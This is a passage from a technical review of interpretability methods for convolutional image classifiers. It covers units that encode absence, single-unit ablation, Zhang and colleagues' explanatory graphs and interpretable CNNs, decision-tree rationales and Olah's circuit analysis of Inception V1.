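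On sparse-autoencoder features, the method changed one label from "spider" to "spider web", which activated the feature more strongly. It also changed "elephant" to "elephant tree", a plant, because the paired images showed other animals and the subtraction removed what an elephant shares with them. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 restored the label "elephant". Across four networks and sets of features, images generated from the method's labels activated the units 6% more than those from CLIP-Dissect's labels and 11% more than those from Linear Explanations. But Linear Explanations had the highest correlation with activations on real photographs, at 0.28 compared with 0.26, even when both methods could choose from the contrastive labels. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on whether the test measures how strongly a label's generated images activate the unit or how well the label predicts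 activations on real photographs.

### Units that respond to an absence

Labels usually name something that is present in an image, but a unit can also depend on something being absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. This requires only a negative weight and something else that activates the unit. For example, let $s$ measure the features of an Irish setter and $p$ those of a spaniel's snout, and let

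$$
a=\max(0,\,s-p).
$$

With $s=1$, the activation is 1 without the snout and 0 with it. The unit's top images contain only setters, so neither they nor an image from activation maximisation would show that the spaniel's snout matters.

The NOT in a logical formula doesn't solve this problem. "Dog AND NOT grass" can score well because the active pixels rarely lie on grass, even if adding grass has no effect on the unit. To compare absence with inhibition, Hesse and colleagues pasted a 48-pixel square into a corner of the 100 photographs that most activated each channel in a network's last convolutional layer. In VGG-19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. It fell to 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the channel least. For channels whose formula contained a NOT, patches showing the negated concept gave an average activation of 2.51, almost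 the same as random patches (2.53).

One recommendation is to look at the images that activate a unit least, as well as those that activate it most. This should be done with the value before the ReLU, because an image that suppresses the unit and one that is irrelevant to it can both give 0 after the ReLU. In ResNet-50, channels that responded to one breed of dog often seemed to be suppressed by features of similar breeds.

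A classifier can remain biased if a correction overlooks how it uses the absence of a feature. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. They then discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It still used the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer, and recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when they had patches beside them. Discouraging both uses raised this to 43%.

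### Removing single units

Researchers test whether a network uses a unit by ablating it, which means fixing its activation at zero or another constant for every image. Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test whether units with higher class selectivity mattered more. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

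More selective units did not matter more. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.43, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units might even harm performance, and warn that studying them, or finding their optimal inputs by activation maximisation, may be misleading. They add that they measured selectivity only for classes, so the result may not hold for units selective for features such as wheels or fur.

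Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can damage particular classes far more than average accuracy shows. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, removing a conv5 unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. If no other class changed, this would lower the average over 365 classes by 50/365, or 0.14 points.

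Removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for over half of the conv5 units. Removing more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more. The two studies' measurements are therefore consistent, but the studies differ on which kind of accuracy loss shows that a unit is important.

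Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes could exaggerate the effect, because some class will lose accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues checked this by removing random directions from the same layer, which did less damage to the worst-affected class. They also tested whether a unit's concepts predict which class loses the most accuracy. A simple classifier fitted to three trained copies of AlexNet predicted the right class for 39% of the units in two other copies, far more often than random guessing would. This links what a unit responds to with what the network uses it for, though the prediction was wrong for most units.

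Bau and colleagues extended the test to the units most important to each class. In the last convolutional layer of their scene-trained VGG-16, they ranked all 512 units by how much removing each one damaged the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects on other images:

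| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes showed the same pattern. Removing the 20 units most important to a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average. Units that were important to many classes also tended to match labelled concepts better.

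Freiesleben finds the evidence from single units unconvincing, since removing one lowered class accuracy by only about 8% on average. Network Dissection matched up to 37 units of a ResNet to "airplane", and Freiesleben expects that removing them all would only slightly impair the recognition of aeroplanes. The ski-resort result makes this less likely, because removing just 20 units brought accuracy close to chance. But Bau and colleagues chose those units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, not by their labels. Their experiment shows that the network needs the supposed snow unit to recognise ski resorts, but a unit that responded to any large white area could be just as necessary. To test the label, one would have to check whether removing the unit impairs the recognition of scenes that depend on snow but not of scenes that merely contain white areas.

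### When an ablation misleads

Removing a unit may have no effect because other units carry the same information. Suppose two units, $a_1$ and $a_2$, both equal 1 when there is a bed, and the score for "bedroom" is

$$
z=1-\max(0,\,1-a_1-a_2).
$$

With both units intact, the score for a photograph with a bed is 1. Setting either unit alone to zero leaves the score at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Removing them one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports such redundancy in a trained network, where different units represented some of the same features.

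Training with dropout can make units more redundant. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can compensate by copying information to several units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the channels of conv5, removing a single unit did much less damage to the worst-affected class, and far fewer units matched a concept. Dropout lowered overall accuracy by only two percentage points. A network may therefore still use a concept even if ablating one unit has little effect, because other units may carry the same information.

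The opposite error can occur when the replacement value is unnatural. Suppose a unit's activation $a$ is between 5 and 6 on every photograph, and a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0,\,5-a)$. The second unit outputs 0 on every photograph, but it outputs 5 when the first is set to zero. The network may then fail because it receives a value that no photograph produces, even if it never used the first unit's variation between 5 and 6.

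Using the unit's average activation avoids the problem in this example but can create it elsewhere. If a unit is 0 on 95% of photographs and 10 on the rest, its average is 0.5, a value it never takes, while zero is its usual state. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that fixing channels at their average did more damage than setting them to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. Zero isn't neutral for every unit either. A spaniel's snout suppresses the setter unit, so setting that unit to zero sends the next layer the same value it would receive if the snout were there.

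## Building and testing an explanatory graph

Labelling or ablating a channel treats it as a single unit, but its feature map can peak in several places on the same object. In a network that recognises horses, for example, one channel may respond to both the head and the neck. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2018) proposed a way to separate such peaks without part labels. The method sorts a channel's peaks into part patterns, which are peaks that follow the same part of the object from image to image. Each part pattern becomes a node in a layered graph, and edges connect it to patterns in the layer above that tend to appear with it in the same arrangement.

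They argue that earlier methods reveal too little about a channel. Activation maximisation may show only one of its patterns, and Network Dissection uses only its highest values. The graph is meant to account for weaker peaks too. Later that year, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) published *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, an extended version with more comparisons.

### Which peaks count as parts

In a single photograph, a channel may peak on parts of the animal, on a patch of texture and on something in the background. The feature map alone doesn't show which is which. The method assumes that if a peak marks part of an animal, other channels will peak on neighbouring regions at roughly the same offsets in every photograph. For example, a peak on a horse's ear should come with peaks on the face just below it, whereas a peak on a fence post may be to the left of the horse in one photograph and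 to the right in the next.

Zhang and colleagues build the graph from the top layer down, although the network computes each layer from the one below it. Patterns in the upper layers usually cover larger parts and are more distinctive, so their positions help determine which peaks to keep in the layer below.

The graph can skip some of the convolutional layers. For VGG-16, the researchers chose the ninth, tenth, twelfth and thirteenth. They allowed 40 nodes for each channel in the lower two layers and 20 for each channel in the upper two. Each layer has 512 channels, so the graph has 61,440 nodes. The same layers produce about a million values for one 224-pixel photograph. Zhang and Zhu describe the graph as a compression of the feature maps. They also compare it to a dictionary, because each photograph activates only a small share of its entries.

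### A mixture model of one feature map

The model treats a feature map as a scatter of points, which Zhang and colleagues call activation entities. If $f_x$ is the normalised activation at position $x$, the number of points there is

$$
F(x)=\beta\max(0,f_x),
$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that they set to 1. An activation of 3 counts as three points in the same place, and a negative value counts as none.

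Each point comes either from one of the channel's $N$ nodes or from a noise component, which covers background and texture. The probability of the whole feature map $X$ is

$$
P(X\mid R,\theta)=\prod_x\Big[\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{V}P(p_x\mid V,R,\theta)\Big]^{F(x)}.
$$

Here $p_x$ is the location of $x$ in the input image, and the sum runs over the nodes $V$ and the noise component. $R$ contains the positions already found for the nodes in the layer above, and $\theta$ contains the quantities to learn. Each node gives a high density to positions near its predicted location, while the noise component gives the same low density to every position.

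The model divides each activation among the components in proportion to these densities. Suppose a channel has a head node predicted at pixel 50 along one axis and a neck node predicted at pixel 90. Both have a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and the noise density is 0.001 everywhere. The model then assigns about 97% of an activation at pixel 56 to the head node, 3% to noise and less than 1% to the neck node. An activation at pixel 130 is 40 pixels from the nearer node, so the model assigns 99% of it to noise, however strong it is.

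A node's predicted location changes from photograph to photograph, because it depends on where its linked nodes in the layer above have appeared. Let $\mu_V$ be the usual position of node $V$ and $\mu_{V'}$ the usual position of a linked node $V'$. If $V'$ appears at $p_{V'}$ in a particular photograph, it has moved by $p_{V'}-\mu_{V'}$, and $V$ should have moved by about the same amount. Every link gives a bell curve around the position it predicts, and the model multiplies these curves:

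$$
P(p\mid V,R,\theta)=\gamma\prod_{V'\in E_V}\mathcal N\big(p\;\big|\;\mu_V+p_{V'}-\mu_{V'},\;\sigma_{V'}^2\big)^{1/M}.
$$

$E_V$ is the set of $M$ linked nodes ($M=15$ in the main experiments), $\sigma_{V'}$ is the spread of each link, and $\gamma$ is a constant that roughly normalises the result.

The exponent $1/M$ turns the product into a kind of average. The logarithm is, up to terms that don't depend on $p$,

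$$
-\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{V'\in E_V}\frac{\big(p-\mu_V-(p_{V'}-\mu_{V'})\big)^2}{\sigma_{V'}^2},
$$

which is highest at $p=\mu_V+\Delta$, where

$$
\Delta=\frac{\sum_{V'}(p_{V'}-\mu_{V'})/\sigma_{V'}^2}{\sum_{V'}1/\sigma_{V'}^2}.
$$

The predicted shift is therefore the average of the shifts above, with more weight on the links that vary less. The exponent also keeps the standard deviation of the prediction from becoming too small. Fifteen links, each with a standard deviation of 10, give a combined standard deviation of 10. Without the exponent it would be $10/\sqrt{15}$, or 2.6, which would treat the links as independent measurements even though all the positions come from the same network and photograph.

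### Finding a node in a new photograph

To locate a node, the method scores every position in its channel by activation and fit,

$$
S_V(x)=F(x)\,P(p_x\mid V,R,\theta),
$$

and picks the position with the highest score. Take two upper nodes that usually appear at 100 and 140 on one axis but appear at 110 and 146 in a new photograph. They have moved by 10 and 6, which averages 8 if both links have the same spread. A lower node that usually appears at 120 should therefore be at 128.

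Suppose the lower node's channel has two peaks, one of strength 2 at 126 and one of strength 3 at 60, and that the standard deviation is 10. Leaving out the constant factor, the scores are

$$
2\,e^{-2^2/200}\approx1.96\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3\,e^{-68^2/200}\approx3\times10^{-10}.
$$

The method assigns the node to 126, while someone who looked only at the channel's strongest response would have examined the area at 60. Strength still matters at close range, since the method would have chosen a peak of strength 3 within about 9 pixels of 128.

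The method locates each node separately, so two nodes of the same channel can end up on the same peak. It also returns a position even when the part is hidden, and only a low score indicates that the part may be missing.

Averaging shifts works well when an animal moves as a whole, but less well when its size changes. Suppose the animal in the example is one and a half times its usual size, stretched around position 120. The upper nodes then appear at 90 and 150, so their shifts of −10 and 10 cancel out. A node that usually appears at 180 would still be predicted at 180, even though its part is now at 210. The correct peak would be three standard deviations from the prediction, so it would lose about 99% of its score. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by cropping each photograph to the animal's bounding box, which makes the animals more similar in size and position.

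### Learning the positions and links

Learning has to find each node's usual position and choose its links. In the highest layer there is nothing to link to, so each node there has one bell curve at a fixed place in the image. After fitting these nodes, the algorithm records where each one appears in every training photograph. It then does the following in the next layer down:

1. Give each node a random usual position.
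2. Divide every activation among the nodes and the noise component.
3. Move each node's usual position a small step towards the activations that belong to it.
4. For each node, choose the upper nodes that make the observed feature maps most probable, using a greedy search.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a total of 20 rounds, then record the nodes' positions and go down another layer.

This alternation between dividing up the activations and refitting the nodes is a version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for mixture models. With the combined bell curve from above, the update in step 3 is

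$$
\mu_V\leftarrow\mu_V+\eta\sum_{I,x}F(x)\,P(V\mid p_x,R,\theta)\,\frac{p_x-\mu_V-\Delta_{I,V}}{\sigma_V^2},
$$

where $I$ runs over the training photographs, $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma_V$ is the node's spread and $\Delta_{I,V}$ is the predicted shift in photograph $I$. An activation pulls a node towards itself in proportion to its strength and to the share of it that belongs to the node. In the head-and-neck example, the activation at 56 pulls the head node upwards from 50 and hardly affects the neck node.

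Step 4 favours links to upper nodes that move with the lower one. Suppose the lower node's peak is shifted by 10, 0 and −10 pixels in three photographs. One upper node shifts by 9, 1 and −11, so its predictions are wrong by 1 pixel each time. Another shifts by −5, 8 and 2, so its predictions are wrong by 15, 8 and 12 pixels. The search will choose the first, even if the network has no strong weights between the two channels.

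No step uses the name or location of a part. The only annotations are the labels for training the classifier and the bounding boxes for cropping the images.

### The networks and what their nodes show

Zhang and colleagues built graphs for VGG-16, ResNet-50, the deeper ResNet-152 and the encoder of a VAE-GAN, a generative network whose encoder compresses an image into a code. The graphs for the two ResNets each had three layers, with 128, 256 and 512 channels and 40, 20 and 10 nodes per channel respectively, so each layer had 5,120 nodes.

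The photographs covered 37 animal categories from three collections: 30 from an ImageNet set with labelled animal parts (Animal-Part), six from VOC Part, and the birds of CUB200-2011. Animals are a hard test because their bodies bend. For each category, the researchers fine-tuned a VGG-16 or ResNet pretrained on ImageNet to distinguish that category from background images.

They first displayed each node as a set of 70-pixel squares cut from the photographs where it scored highest. They also drew heat maps of the better-scoring half of the nodes in a layer. The maps covered the animal fairly evenly, while a saliency method called Grad-CAM highlighted only the parts that best distinguished the category. The even coverage fits the graph's purpose of describing the parts the layer responds to. It also reflects the method, since the node scores don't depend on the class score.

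In another test, they kept only the activations assigned to the best-scoring 10% of nodes and set the rest of the layer to zero. A decoder like Dosovitskiy and Brox's then turned the result into an image. The animals' general appearance survived, while the background and small details largely disappeared. This suggests that the nodes mostly lie on the animal, although some of the detail in the images may come from the decoder.

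### Whether a node stays on the same part

The visual examples can't show how consistent the nodes are overall, so Zhang and colleagues measured this in two ways, using networks trained on the CUB bird images.

Human raters provided the first measure, purity. For each node, the researchers selected the highest-scoring photographs that together made up about 30% of the node's total score. The raters counted how many of the marked regions showed the same part. For comparison, the raters judged whole channels in the same way, using either all the activations in the feature map or only its highest peak. The nodes were purer than the channels, which often mixed several parts.

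One of the comparisons gave the nodes an advantage. Because there were many more nodes than channels, the researchers also averaged the purity of just the highest-scoring nodes, taking as many as there were channels. In the second layer of the VGG-16 graph, they compared the top 512 of 20,480 nodes with all 512 channels. The result shows that the graph contains many consistent nodes, but a user who picks a node at random may get a less consistent one. Purity is also a kind of precision, so it doesn't count the photographs in which the part is visible but the node scores poorly or settles elsewhere.

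The second measure, location instability, used the marked positions of each bird's head, back and tail. If a node always marks the beak, its distance from the head should hardly vary. Let $d^{\text{head}}$, $d^{\text{back}}$ and $d^{\text{tail}}$ be the distances from the node's position to the three landmarks, divided by the diagonal of the image. The instability is the average of their standard deviations over photographs:

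$$
\frac{\operatorname{sd}(d^{\text{head}})+\operatorname{sd}(d^{\text{back}})+\operatorname{sd}(d^{\text{tail}})}{3}.
$$

The researchers compared the 500 top-scoring nodes with the 500 most active channels, each on its 20 best photographs. For each channel, they used the position of its highest activation.

| Network | Channels | Graph nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.1398 | 0.0638 | 54% |
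| ResNet-50 | 0.1328 | 0.0848 | 36% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.1346 | 0.0858 | 36% |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.1944 | 0.1066 | 45% |

The figures for VGG-16 correspond to about 44 pixels for channels and 20 for nodes on a 224 × 224 pixel image. Two older methods of finding parts scored 0.1341 and 0.2291, both much worse than the nodes.

The reduction is large, and the landmarks were not used to learn the graph. But the test is close to the rule that selects the nodes. Nodes are selected for peaks that keep a stable position relative to other peaks, and the test measures how stable their distance is from landmarks on the same bird. The choice of test photographs adds to this overlap. A node's 20 best photographs are chosen by a score that includes how well its peak fits the predicted position, so photographs in which the peak strays are unlikely to be included, whereas a channel's photographs are chosen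 by activation alone.

A method can score as stable without detecting anything. Suppose the head is at pixels 40, 50 and 60 in three cropped photographs. A rule that always answers 100 is 60, 50 and 40 pixels from the head, so the standard deviation of its distances is 8. A channel that finds the head exactly in the first two photographs but responds to the tail at 200 in the third has distances of 0, 0 and 140, with a standard deviation of 66. The fixed answer therefore scores as much more stable, although it ignores the photograph. Graph nodes do respond to the photograph, but their predicted positions limit how far they can move, and this alone will lower the instability.

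Comparing the nodes with fixed points in the cropped image would show how much of the improvement comes from this limit. Another useful control would be a graph of an untrained network, following the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps. Random filters also respond to outlines and corners, and on cropped birds some of those responses will keep a stable arrangement. The baselines included neither control. The purity ratings are better evidence that the nodes follow parts, because people judged what the regions showed. Cropping may still raise these ratings, since similar places in two cropped images will often contain the same part.

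### Finding a head from three examples

If the nodes follow parts reliably, a few labelled examples should be enough to connect them to a name such as "head". Zhang and colleagues tested this with an And-Or graph, a hierarchy of combinations and alternatives. An AND node combines the evidence from all its children, and an OR node selects the best one. Their graph had four levels:

- The part itself, such as "head", is an OR node that selects the best of three templates.
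- Each template is an AND node that adds up the scores of many part patterns.
- Each part pattern is a node from the explanatory graph and acts as an OR node, because it selects one position in its channel.
- The positions in the feature map are at the bottom.

Each template comes from one photograph with a box around the head. To choose the template's patterns, the method multiplies every node's score by a bell curve centred on the marked head, with a standard deviation of 30% of the image width, or 67 pixels in a 224-pixel image. It then keeps the top 10% of nodes on two of the collections (6,144 nodes for VGG-16) and the top 40% on VOC Part. A template can therefore include patterns on the neck or shoulders as well as the head.

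The method stores the displacement from each pattern to the centre of the marked head. In a new photograph, adding each pattern's displacement to its position gives an estimate of the head's centre, and the template averages these estimates. If an ear pattern appears at 60 with a displacement of 12, an eye pattern at 75 with −2 and a neck pattern at 110 with −30, the estimates are 72, 73 and 80, so the predicted centre is 75.

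The researchers compared this with other methods given the same three examples. One, supervised mining, also used an And-Or graph but relied on the part annotations to extract its patterns from the network. The table shows the average normalised distance between the predicted and true positions of the head, where lower is better.

| Collection | Explanatory graph | Supervised mining | Best other method |
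|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-Part | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| VOC Part | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.244 |
| CUB birds | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.233 |

Zhang (2019), in *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, summarises the results as a decrease of one to two thirds in localisation error. The decreases are 32%, 27% and 63% relative to the best other method, but only 7%, almost zero and 6% relative to supervised mining. Much of the advantage may therefore come from combining many patterns in an And-Or graph, which supervised mining also does. The explanatory graph's own contribution is finding equally useful patterns without part annotations, and the same patterns can be used for other parts.

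The extended version also counted how often the predicted box overlapped the true one with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. On Animal-Part, the explanatory graph succeeded in 39.1% of cases, and the best baseline, Fast R-CNN, in 31.9%. Fast R-CNN is an object detector that the researchers had tuned first to find whole animals and then to find heads. The test is demanding for it because three head boxes are very little data for such a large model.

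The results varied a great deal between animals. For birds, the explanatory graph succeeded in 40.3% of cases and Fast R-CNN in 5.0%, but Fast R-CNN did better for pigs (39.0% against 15.2%) and cattle (36.2% against 27.6%). Zhang and colleagues say that detectors did better in very few cases, and that this happened because their method locates the centre of a part without carefully modelling its size. By the overlap measure, however, Fast R-CNN did better for 10 of the 30 animals. Their explanation still fits most of these cases, because Fast R-CNN did better by distance only for elephants. For cat heads, for example, the graph located the centres more accurately but produced fewer boxes with enough overlap.

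Size doesn't explain every failure. On VOC Part, the graph's boxes were correct for 8.2% of cows, compared with 18.7% for Fast R-CNN. Five of the nine other methods in the distance comparison also located the centre of the head more accurately than the graph did. Averaged over all six VOC animals, the graph still had the best overlap result, with 20.3% against 15.5%.

These experiments are better evidence than location instability that the nodes carry information about parts, because a fixed arrangement of points could not by itself follow the head across poses. They also show that the information is useful for another task. As with a linear probe, however, the classifier may not use the information that helps to locate a head when it recognises the animal.

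### What a split by position can miss

The graph separates a channel's peaks by their position relative to other peaks. The nodes of one channel all use the same activations and differ only in their usual positions and links, so the method cannot directly compare what two peaks look like in the image. If a channel detects eyes, the left and right eye may become two nodes, although the channel detects the same feature in both places. If it responds to ears on some animals and horns on others, and both occur in the same place above the head, one node may cover both.

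This matters most for polysemantic units. In the purity, instability and localisation tests, each classifier had to recognise only one kind of animal, and the horse's head and neck appeared in different places in the same photograph. But the cat faces and car fronts that excite unit 4e:55 of Inception V1 appear in different photographs and can both be near the centre of the crop. A graph might assign them to the same node if similar links predicted their positions. *DUNE*, which splits a unit by its inputs, could separate them even if they were in the same position.

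The number of nodes also does not show how many distinct patterns a channel has, because the researchers choose that number and use it for every channel in a layer. A VGG-16 channel in one of the lower two layers gets 40 nodes whether it responds to two parts or to twenty. Some nodes may rarely score highly, and others may follow nearly the same peak. To estimate the number of distinct patterns, researchers would have to remove weak nodes and merge duplicates, then check whether the count remained stable when learning began from other random positions.

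Textures are a larger omission. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that separating textural patterns from the channels is still difficult. Fur can excite a channel all over an animal's body, with no single peak at a fixed position relative to the head, so much of that activity will be assigned to the noise component, even though it may be useful to the classifier. For a unit that responds mostly to fur, like the one in Inception V1, a graph of parts could leave out most of what the unit does.

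The AAAI paper calls the graph "a rough representation of the CNN", and Zhang writes that nobody will ever explain all the information in a deep network accurately. The aim Zhang proposes is to explain most of it and to state how much. In an illustrative breakdown, 83% of a layer's information represents object parts, 7% represents textures and 10% has no interpretation. The mixture model could supply a related figure for a real layer. If $r(x)$ is the share of the activation at $x$ that belongs to noise, then

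$$
1-\frac{\sum_x F(x)\,r(x)}{\sum_x F(x)}
$$

is the fraction of the activation that the nodes account for. A layer with a total activation of 100, of which 40 belongs to noise, would score 60%. The figure would depend on the density chosen for the noise component, and it would measure activation rather than importance, but it would show how much the graph leaves out. The reported tests evaluate the nodes themselves and don't include such a figure.

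Zhang and Zhu also describe a way to avoid splitting channels after training. In what they call an interpretable convolutional network, an extra term in the training objective encourages each channel to respond to one part of one category and to stay inactive on other categories. But this produces a different network, so it can't explain an already trained classifier.

### What an edge records

An edge in the explanatory graph means that two patterns tend to occur together in a stable arrangement. This may be because the network uses the lower pattern to compute the upper one, or just because both lie on the same animal. Suppose a lower channel responds to saddles and an upper channel to horses' backs. Their activation peaks move together from photograph to photograph, so an edge between them would predict their positions well. But the upper channel might respond just as strongly if someone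 set the saddle channel to zero.

The edges also have no sign, so they could not record that Inception V1's units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other. An edge contains only the usual positions of two patterns and the spread around the predicted position. It is also unlikely to form between patterns that suppress each other, since they will seldom both be strong in the same photograph.

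The image-synthesis experiment came close to testing whether the nodes matter to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues removed every activation not assigned to the best nodes, but passed the result to a decoder instead of the rest of the classifier. If they had passed it to the classifier and the class score had stayed about the same, the retained activations would have been enough for the classification. Removing only the activations assigned to one node would test whether the classification depends on that part pattern. Both tests would have the usual problem with ablation: zeros may be unnatural activation values.

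Testing an edge would mean changing the lower pattern and measuring the upper one. In the VGG-16 graph, some edges connect the tenth convolutional layer to the twelfth. The network has no weights directly between these layers, so any influence has to pass through the eleventh, which the graph leaves out.

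## Graphs whose edges follow the network's computation

The edges of an explanatory graph show which patterns occur together, not which ones the network uses to compute others. Other methods take their edges from the network's weights, from gradients, or from experiments that change one unit and measure the effect on another. These methods also need nodes with a clear meaning.

### Training each filter to follow one part

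*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017), from the same group as the explanatory graph, changes the training to try to get clearer nodes. It adds a term to the loss that pushes each filter in the top convolutional layers to respond to one part of one category. The method needs no part labels.

For a feature map with $n\times n$ positions, the loss uses $n^2+1$ templates. The first $n^2$ each describe an ideal map with a single peak at a position $\mu$:

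$$
T_\mu(p)=\tau\max\Big(1-\beta\,\frac{\|p-\mu\|_1}{n},\,-1\Big),
$$

where $\|p-\mu\|_1$ counts the horizontal and vertical steps from the peak, $\tau$ is a positive constant and $\beta=4$. On a 14×14 map, the template equals $\tau$ at the peak, crosses zero between three and four steps away and reaches $-\tau$ at seven. The last template is $-\tau$ everywhere and describes the ideal map for images of other categories.

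The fit between a feature map $x$ and a template $T$ is the sum of $x(p)\,T(p)$ over all positions, and $p(x\mid T)$ is proportional to the exponential of the fit. The loss is the negative mutual information between maps and templates:

$$
\text{Loss}=-\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x\mid T)\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)}.
$$

It is low when each feature map clearly matches one template. With $\tau=1$, a map with a single peak of 3 has a fit of 3 to the template centred there. Adding a second peak of 2, eight steps away, lowers the fit to 1, so training tends to remove the second peak. The network also multiplies each map by the template centred on its highest value and sets negative results to zero, which removes distant peaks entirely.

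Zhang and colleagues measured part consistency by recording how often a filter's active region overlapped its best-matching part with an intersection over union above 0.2, five times the cut-off in Network Dissection. The table shows results for the six animals in VOC Part, with the ordinary network first and the interpretable one second.

| Network | Part consistency | Accuracy, one animal against other images | Accuracy, six animals |
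|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.35 → 0.65 | 95.4% → 93.9% | – |
| VGG-M | 0.36 → 0.71 | 96.8% → 94.2% | 81.9% → 88.0% |
| VGG-S | 0.26 → 0.39 | 97.7% → 95.5% | 78.2% → 86.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 98.7% → 95.4% | 89.7% → 91.6% |

The extra term lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points when the network had to recognise one animal, but accuracy rose when it had to distinguish six. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters make the rest of training easier. The interpretable networks also had an additional convolutional layer, which may explain some of the gain. The researchers computed the consistency scores after the mask had deleted distant peaks, so part of the improvement in those scores may come from the mask and not from what the filters learned to detect.

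Most of the filters came to represent heads. The researchers left out residual networks, in which skip connections usually mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map.

### Decision trees over parts

Even if a filter always follows the same part, the classifier may not rely on it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, examined how the fully connected layers use these filters. For a given image, each ReLU in those layers is either on or off, so the class score $y$ is locally a linear function of the filters' activations $x_d$:

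$$
y\approx\sum_d g_d\,x_d+b,\qquad g_d=\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_d}.
$$

The product $g_d x_d$ is the contribution of filter $d$, and the list of gradients is the image's rationale. For example, head filters might contribute most for a standing bird and wing filters for a flying one.

The tree starts with one leaf for each training image of the category. The algorithm then repeatedly merges two groups, choosing pairs whose merger preserves the ability to tell the category from other images. Each merged node stores an average rationale and drops filters that contribute little. In a tree for bird photographs, five nodes just below the root summarised all the images, while the hundredth layer had 430 nodes.

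Zhang and colleagues then assigned each filter to a body part and added up the contributions. To check the totals, they removed all the activations for a part and measured how much the class score changed. For birds, the estimates from the five top nodes were off by an average of 1.3% of the class score. Individual filters matched much less well. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the image's own rationale, the top nodes scored 0.21 and the hundredth layer 0.37. Errors in individual filters may cancel when summed by part, so the tree, which Zhang and colleagues call an approximate explanation, is a better guide to parts than to filters.

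An edge in this tree leads from a general rationale to a more specific one, so it doesn't connect two features. The contributions inside each node are the only links between features and the prediction.

### Reading the weights of Inception V1

Olah and colleagues take their edges directly from the weights. They call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. Its nodes are mostly single units, which they first interpret with synthetic images and top-activating photographs. In a layer with 5×5 filters, a 5×5 grid of weights connects each lower unit to each upper one. The lower unit excites the upper one from positions where the weight is positive and inhibits it from positions where the weight is negative.

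In one circuit, early detectors for short curves feed a detector for longer ones. When an early detector has the same orientation as the later one, the positive weights between them form a curve, so the later detector adds up evidence from short tangents along that curve. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same positions.

The car detector in mixed4c combines windows, wheels and car bodies. In a toy version with only two positions, top and bottom, the window weights are 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, the wheel weights are −1 and 1, and the body weights are 0.5 at both. An upright car with windows at the top, and wheels and body at the bottom, gives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The same car upside down gives −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. We can therefore predict from the weights that the unit won't respond to upside-down cars, and test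 this by turning a photograph over.

The weights also show why some units in the next layer respond to both dogs and cars. The network has a separate car unit, and the next layer mixes its output into dog units. Olah and colleagues take this as evidence of superposition, since a network that could only detect cars and dogs together would not have a separate car unit. This is a single example, and the weights into the dog units don't show whether later layers recover the car information.

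The best evidence for these circuits comes from changing or rebuilding them. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk on the same work, Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right. The team also set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers by hand, using a program based on their account of the curve circuit, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the originals. At that point, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 or so units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

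Many small weights remain unexplained even in the curve circuit. The published weights also simplify the network. Many blocks in Inception V1 first compress their input into a few intermediate channels, and Olah and colleagues multiply the weights on both sides of this step, ignoring the ReLU between them. If a lower unit has a weight of −2 to an intermediate channel, and that channel has a weight of −1 to the upper unit, the product is 2, which looks like excitation. But if the intermediate channel is already at zero, raising the lower unit has no effect.

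### The Visual Concept Connectome

Interpreting weights by hand is slow, and each weight connects only neighbouring layers. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, build a graph automatically for one class at a time. Its nodes are groups of similar activation lists, so a concept can be spread over many units. The method needs 50 photographs of the class and a choice of layers:

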